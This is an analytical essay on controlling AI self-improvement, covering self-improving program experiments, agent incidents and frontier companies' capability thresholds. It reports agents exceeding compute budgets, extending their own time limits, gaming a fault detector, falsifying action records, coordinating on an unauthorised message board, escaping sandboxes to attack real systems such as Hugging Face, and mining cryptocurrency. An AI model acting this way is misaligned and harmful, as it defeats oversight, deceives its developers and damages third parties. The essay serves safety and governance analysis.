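The time each generation takes may be easier to control than p. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time to go round the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero, and that recent economic models have made such growth look too easy. On fixed chips, the time needed to train a successor falls only if the method improves. A waiting period sets a minimum directly, which keeps growth finite, but its length clearly matters more than its existence. If each generation is twice as capable as the last and only the waiting period limits the pace, the 90-day wait at the top of Amodei's recommended range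 allows four generations in a year, and capability rises 16-fold. A 60-day wait allows six generations and a 64-fold rise. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted allows 26 generations and a 67 million-fold rise.

A chip ceiling most firmly limits feedback that runs through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from two others, in which AI designs better chips and AI helps to build more of them. It argues that these two could still produce an explosion if the software loop were too weak. There is also a loop through money, since a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. A ceiling on operations closes all three hardware loops to the company under it, whatever the elasticity of substitution. A ceiling on chip-hours leaves the chip-design loop open, because an hour on a better chip counts the same as an hour on a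 worse one but performs more operations.

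## Experiments with self-improving programs on fixed budgets

Since 2023, researchers have tested self-improvement on a small scale. They give a program a task and a budget, let it edit some of its own code or experiments, and measure the result. The program's language model almost always stays the same while the code around it changes, so these experiments test only a mild form of self-improvement. They still provide evidence of what happens to a fixed budget or target when a program optimizes for a score.

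### A program that improved its own improver

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring it by its average accuracy on a puzzle that involves finding a hidden rule in ten-bit strings when some examples are mislabeled. The budget capped the number of calls to the model and to the scoring function.

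With GPT-4, accuracy on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five other tasks not used to develop it, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell from round to round, because a bad change to the improver makes the next change worse.

When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the budget, most of the programs GPT-4 wrote at first stayed within it. The ones that exceeded it scored higher, so the improver selected them. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to get more compute, as long as extra compute raises the score and nothing outside the program enforces the limit.

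They also asked for 10,000 separate improvements to the starting program and counted how many would have run code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. The rate was 0.42% for GPT-4 and 0.12% for GPT-3.5, and a written warning did not lower either. These figures are approximate because the count came from a simple text search. But even a low rate matters when a program draws many proposals. At GPT-4's rate, a set of 100 proposals has about a one in three chance of including at least one that would leave the sandbox.

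### Sakana's AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposed machine-learning experiments, edited the code for them, ran them and wrote papers about the results. Its task was to produce a finished paper, and each run of its code had a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In one case, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it raised the limit from two hours to four.

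The time limit also did not restrict the use of other resources. One run started so many processes that a person had to step in, and another used nearly a terabyte of storage. The later account describes the sandbox as controlled, but according to the original paper, sandboxing was minimal.

The system was not especially capable. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system failed to carry out five of twelve ideas because it could not fix its own coding errors. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. Yet the system could already change its time limit, so a badly placed limit may fail long before a system is good at research.

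### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a benchmark test. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
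2. A second model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents could change their tools and how they worked, but not the underlying model, the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. The budget was 80 new agents. One run on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on fixing real software faults, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of its test tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. That was about as good as the best independently checked open-source agent designed by people.

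Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The scores below are for subsets of SWE-bench and of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Only the best agent so far can be a parent | 39.7% | 30% |
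| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points, while a version in which the starting agent made every change gained 19. The 11-point difference is the evidence that the agents got better at changing themselves. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run, so the comparison did not hold spending fixed. Still, extra money might not have closed the gap, because Zhang and colleagues report that the cheaper version's gains tapered off quickly.

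Some of the improvement also came from using more compute on each task. One change made the agent try a task several times and had another model choose the best attempt. The higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. With a fixed limit on chip-hours, an agent that uses more compute per task could do fewer tasks.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent with two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point with each.

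### A perfect score with the fault still there

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed to have run a test that passed when it had run nothing. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, according to whether a detector found such false claims and whether the agent used its tools. They hid the detector's code because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

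One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had not fixed the fault and had interfered with the fault detection, against instructions.

The top score of 2 is a bounded goal, but the agent that reached it had not fixed anything, and another agent that had made real progress scored lower. A stopping point limits what a system does after it succeeds, but doesn't prevent it from faking success. It may even keep a faked success in place. In the main experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine never picked an agent with a perfect score as a parent, so a false perfect score would have ended work on that line of agents.

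In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a company had promised to stop development at a time horizon of 100 hours, it would be far below the limit under one scoring rule and already well past it under another.

### Successors that also edit the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. The system could rewrite both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes, and it was told how many steps remained. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

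On coding, it did about as well as its predecessor with the same 80 steps, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. It had 100 steps for two other tasks. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, its accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the zero exaggerates the gain because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. When writing reward functions for training a simulated robot, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task did nearly as well on both, and the differences were not statistically significant.

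In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave the original improver 50 steps to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In the median run, it made no progress. They then froze improvers that the system had developed on the other two tasks and gave them the same 50 steps, and these improvers made substantial gains. A limit on the number of steps can therefore become less restrictive as the improver gets better, much as a limit on chip-hours does as algorithms improve. But Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

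Other successors search differently. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a company has no separate improvement phase to cap or inspect.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose design avoids several of the earlier failures. The agent can edit its own harness, but the spending caps and the grading are in a part it cannot edit. Once a run's cost reaches the limit, the run ends at the next call to the model. A separate program does the scoring without relying on the agent's account of what it did. The system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file, and if a change brings a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review.

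The review of large gains would help catch an error like one in STOP, where a badly written scoring function reported an accuracy of over 1,000%, but it would be less useful against a false gain of ordinary size. The agent can also propose new tests, which normally take effect only after a person approves them. In autonomous mode, automatic checks replace that approval, including an audit that looks for ways to exploit the test. The company then depends on those checks to detect when an easier test has replaced a harder one.

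### Doing more with the same chips

A system can do more within a compute limit by making its code faster. Anthropic measures this ability by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

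If a company could speed up all its training 52-fold, 10,000 chip-hours would do the work of 520,000. A speedup that large is very unlikely for a large training run. If the whole gain came from using the chip better, the original code must have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity, and a company that spends heavily on chips would not leave that much unused. The task is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, but it is not good evidence that large training runs can be sped up by the same factor.

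Gains on code that engineers have already optimised are much smaller. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose programs and an automatic test to choose among them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. That part must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

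A 1% saving lets 10,000 chip-hours do the work of about 10,100. Such savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but about 110 of them would have to compound to make algorithms three times as efficient. Much of the growth in algorithmic efficiency must come from changes to what a model computes, which are harder to test than a faster version of the same calculation.

A developer can also get better results from a model after training. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others, who found that using compute for search and revision while a model answers can improve results more than using it on a larger model. A limit on training compute alone would not restrict this use of compute.

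### Research questions without an automatic score

In all the successful examples so far, a program could score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions where this wasn't possible. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' work.

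Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in credits for using the model, separate credits for chips, its own computer and access to the web. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline from five days to six. The agents could choose their own experiments and write any code they needed, but they were not trying to improve themselves.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow. They also objected that one paper drew a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed attempts. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

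The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty chip set-ups and reviewed the literature. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the harness. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators beforehand. Of the eleven who answered the question about errors, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in an error loop.

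Lack of compute does not explain the failures, since one agent used a little over a third of its model credits and the other about 40%. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing worked. Both had an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but they added caveats instead of starting again.

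These agents stopped with most of their credits left, while their own reviewer was still reporting that they had not reached the target. Bostrom's paperclip maker does almost the opposite, since it keeps checking long after it has finished. Cutting the agents' budget would have made little difference unless it was cut by more than half.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model used the budget very differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money before it began to scale up a possible solution, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The result had many of the same faults. In this case, the budget did limit the research, but better planning might have helped as much as more money.

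The researchers found no significant attempts to game the reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. By contrast, METR found that the same model cheated on tasks with fixed targets. This may be because a vague goal such as "write a publishable paper" offers fewer shortcuts than an automatic test. But a few runs cannot establish this, and the agents also knew that experts would examine their work.

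The study has other weaknesses. It covered only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The original researchers had also spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, they published the reviews, and most of the complaints were about basic faults that the AI reviewers had also found, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The results are weaker evidence about newer models, and the team plans to repeat the tests with several of them.

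They also tried, on a small scale, the kind of improvement that had worked for the Darwin Gödel Machine. After some pilot runs, they gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the agents' harness. It made broad changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. Fable 5 may have been a poor choice, since Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. It also had much less feedback than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could test every change on dozens of scored tasks.

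AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and progress might be quick. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether the reviewers could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Training agents against such a reviewer would also give them a fixed target again, and an incentive to game it.

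### Whether programs seek a larger budget

None of these experiments was designed to measure how often agents seek extra compute without being asked. The closest evidence comes from the two oldest. In STOP, at least one program proposed by GPT-4 tried to get a larger allowance of model calls, and The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit. In both cases, a specific limit constrained the system, and more compute would have helped it directly.

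The Opus 4.8 agents never ran out of budget, so they had less reason to look for more. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of credits, but a program outside the model checked the budgets and controlled whether the run continued. These runs therefore provide little evidence of what a capable agent would do if it were short of compute and could get more. A better test would give agents a task they could clearly finish with a larger budget, make extra chips available, and record how often they took them.

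At the first deadline in the Kirgis experiment, the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated below the standard for acceptance, with a list of what they would do if they had longer. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the best the agents could do, so they gave them another 24 hours. The extension was harmless in an experiment, but a company that wants the best from its system will have the same reason to raise a limit.

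## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits set for them

AI companies train and test agents on a far larger scale than Kirgis and colleagues did, often with weaker limits, and several have reported agents that exceeded those limits. These reports cannot be used to estimate reliably how often this happens, because the cases are not a random sample and companies do not publish all of them, but they include failures that no experimenter thought to test for.

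### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

The incident most relevant to compute limits involved ROME, an open-source agent for coding and other tasks that require tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox with restricted network access, on chips the team had set aside for training. The agent used some of those chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

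The team does not say how many chips the agent diverted or for how long. It learned of the problem early one morning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. At first the team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred over several training runs. They coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself.

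The agent had not been asked to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks did not require it. The team concluded that the mining was one of the "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while rewarding it for results during training. "Instrumental" implies that the mining served some other goal, but the team did not identify that goal in its account. An agent rewarded for finishing a coding task gains nothing from cryptocurrency unless it can spend the money on the task. The agent may only have been trying commands it had learned from its training data.

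Some sceptics have suggested that an outsider planted instructions for the agent, that an employee did the mining, or that the team made the story up. The match between the alerts and the agent's logs is evidence against mining by an employee. It is weaker evidence against planted instructions, since an agent that found them in a file would also have started the actions itself. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the logs.

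Even if the account is right, the agent misused chips it already had rather than obtaining more. A ceiling on chip-hours would have limited how much the agent could mine, but it would not have revealed the mining, which would have counted like any other work. Mining also produces money, which an agent could use to rent chips that the ceiling doesn't count, although the team does not report that this agent spent any.

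### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent one task from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Each agent had a limited budget, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But many of them worked together, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

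OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

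Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alert about its internal systems.

The two investigations disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had earlier given much the same explanation. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

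METR's explanation is more convincing. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for solutions. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But its inquiry had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they wrote. They could not read all the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught some of these agents' errors and expects it missed others.

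On either account, the agents' goal was a passing score on a finite task. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, they already had what the task required but kept working because they doubted it would count.

### A test with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional setting. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude models used it to break into the systems of three real organisations.

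Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began its review on 23 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

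Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. It concluded that the models were doing what the test asked, mostly in the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. This explains some of the runs better than others:

- Claude Opus 4.7 made four of the six runs. In each, it eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it did not stop for that reason.
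- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, after scanning about 9,000 others.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic takes its behaviour as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. Three incidents with different tasks are too few to establish this.

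Mythos 5 also provided the clearest case of an agent seeking resources as a means to an end. Its assigned task was only to find one flag, but its plan required an online account, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number to open one. They all failed, and it found a free alternative.

### Tasks with an end that agents could not reach

All the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had bounded goals, since an agent that captured its flag had nothing more to gain. But a bounded goal gives an agent no stopping point if the agent never reaches it. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

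A company could make giving up an acceptable way to finish, for example by rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that its task is impossible. The company would then need to know which tasks are impossible, or the agent could collect the reward by giving up on difficult ones. This can be hard to know. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, although their developers had not meant to include any that were.

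OpenAI traced similar behaviour to routine tasks that, unlike cybersecurity tests, did not ask the agent to break into anything. In May, during training, it gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete, but the agent could not open some of the files it needed and tried to break through to the internet to get them. A few days later, another agent was missing a database of proteins and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Notes like this grew into the first message board.

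OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in this way. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents tried more and more often to probe systems outside the task. The company had set narrow tasks, but its rewards were also teaching agents a general habit of looking for workarounds when they got stuck.

Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI gave them a larger reasoning budget. This is good evidence for compute limits, because it suggests that a smaller budget would have kept more agents within bounds. But a smaller budget would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring the most its models could do, which was the purpose of the test.

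Budgets for individual agents did not limit the group. METR describes an agent that handed its research to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Other agents with little budget left agreed to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would help the rest. If copies of the benchmark system in the running example could do the same, a limit of 10,000 chip-hours on each copy would do little to limit the group, and the company would need one limit for all the copies together.

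None of these agents was improving itself or building a successor, and apart from ROME there is little sign that any of them aimed to get more computing power. OpenAI's agents took over a machine that someone else had rented from a cloud company, but used it mainly to reach the internet. The incidents therefore provide almost no evidence of how often a self-improving system would try to get more chips, but they are better evidence of how well a company's barriers would hold if it did.

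### Whether better engineering would have held

Much of what went wrong was ordinary carelessness. Anthropic's models could reach the internet without getting past any barrier, and checking the connection before the tests would have revealed the problem. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is a fair description of how the models reached the internet, though it is also a convenient conclusion for the company that trained them.

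Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the breach. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal software service with traffic, and it failed. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and repaired it, but incident responders did not recognize the significance of the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

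The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and harness could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. An automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested runs.

Cutting the agents off also worked. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but could not identify it. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access the next day, some noted that it no longer worked and decided to wait. Clegg's advice to pull the plug would have been sound here, but no one at OpenAI knew there was a reason to do so.

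The strongest evidence against the engineering reply is that OpenAI's fix did not contain the agents. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the route agents had used to gain control of the software service. Within days, they got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

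A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be seven, and just one agent found the Hugging Face logins and shared them with the others. This calculation is crude, because agents drew one another into the attack, and with far fewer of them the message board might never have become active.

Better monitoring would help only if the records are accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it ran. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are consistent only if METR was reading different records. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents did not try to hide their reasoning, so a monitor that read it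 would probably have caught them.

Outsiders also need to hear about failures to judge whether the repairs are working. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

The incident that most resembles automated AI research did much less damage. IT Brief UK describes a test in which an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model found a better training method, then spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access so that it could post the method publicly, as the benchmark's instructions called for. Earlier models had tried this, failed and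 given up, so tests on them would have suggested that the restrictions were adequate. A company that relies on containment during self-improvement has the same problem with every new model, because it can test its barriers only on the models it already has.

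## Rules AI companies apply to automated AI research

Several AI companies have decided in advance what they will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a rule, called a capability threshold, consists of a measurement, a trigger and a response. The policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* call for tests during training and before and after deployment, and for a halt if a company's safeguards fall short.

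In the running example, the company could measure how long each successor takes to build and require a person to approve every later change once that time falls to half its present length. The response comes too late if the company measures the wrong thing or sets the trigger at too large a speedup. The rule also doesn't bind the company if it can rewrite the response once the trigger is reached.

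### Three sets of thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's test is whether AI has sped up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine-learning research. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

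| Company and level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt |
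| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one, because of AI | Models that are harder to steal, and monitoring of all internal AI development |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A response plan approved inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost | A response plan approved inside the company |

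OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest response, but its trigger comes late. Anthropic's trigger comes earlier and doesn't require a halt. Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "substantially", so honest reviewers could disagree about whether a given speed-up counts.

The safeguards OpenAI requires at its High level mainly protect the model from theft. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model at this level before it uses the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires a report on such safeguards only if the model can also carry out long sequences of actions without direction.

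OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 post on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was preparing another version. Anthropic revised its threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

### How late a fivefold trigger comes

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, is hard to measure and leaves the decision to OpenAI. It rejects the leading indicator because little time to act remains once a model does research better than the best people, which leaves the lagging indicator.

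If "several months" means six, working at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months of progress, which the essay rounds up to about three years. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new model generation every four weeks, so the company could build six generations before it had to stop. A trigger set at a twofold speed-up, also requiring six months of evidence, would allow 12 months of progress.

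More progress accumulates while research is speeding up. Suppose the pace rises by the same percentage every month and reaches fivefold after a year. It passes twofold after about five months. The table assumes that the pace then holds steady for six months at whichever level the company uses as its trigger, and that algorithmic efficiency triples with each year's worth of progress:

| | Twofold trigger | Fivefold trigger |
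|---|---|---|
| Progress while speeding up | 7.5 months | 30 months |
| Progress during six months at the trigger | 12 months | 30 months |
| Total, at the 2024 pace | 19.5 months | 60 months |
| What 10,000 chip-hours are worth by then | 59,000 | 2.4 million |

The one-year climb is hypothetical, and a slower one would add more progress in both columns. The length of the test matters too. If Anthropic waited for a full year of evidence that progress was running at twice the usual pace, 24 months of progress would accumulate in that year alone, not far short of the 30 months that OpenAI's trigger allows in six months.

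The essay is also right that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, a way of comparing one with another, or "several months". But it goes too far in suggesting that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in measurement error. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic (1.5 to 2.8) is too imprecise to show whether the company has passed twofold, but it easily rules out fivefold. OpenAI's high trigger is easier to detect, but more progress accumulates before it is reached.

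The essay points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the model's system card (the safety document published with it) lists no outside tests for self-improvement. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, or about 330 working hours, as judged by an independent body. This threshold has the advantage of being a number, but it is not easy to measure. METR's lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11 hours and more than 270 hours, so the model could be nearly five doublings below the threshold or almost at it. At the essay's rate of 3.5 months per doubling, the gap between those estimates represents well over a year of progress.

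A defender of OpenAI could reply that the High level is the early warning. The framework says that OpenAI will need to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then to be ready for Critical. This partly answers the complaint about lateness, but only the security controls are a firm requirement at High.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since suggested a more measurable scale, with shared thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity is also hard to apply to self-improvement because it measures how good a model is rather than how much it speeds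 up research.

### Anthropic's results on its own test

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

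Later estimates came closer to the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it included unreleased Anthropic models. The company's strongest internal models do the research, so a test based on public models will tend to lag.

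Whether the 1.9 figure means that Anthropic has nearly reached its threshold of 2 depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess as about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for 0.72, and the figure to compare with 2 is 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.44 at the ends of METR's interval, so Anthropic could be some way short of the threshold or well past it. Much of the answer depends on the 80% estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

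In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed that threshold.

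Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, which promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He also stressed METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is a fair point about full recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic's threshold is about speed, which a company can reach with people still in charge.

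### From a promise to pause to a plan

Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table that lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold alongside what it recommends for the whole industry.

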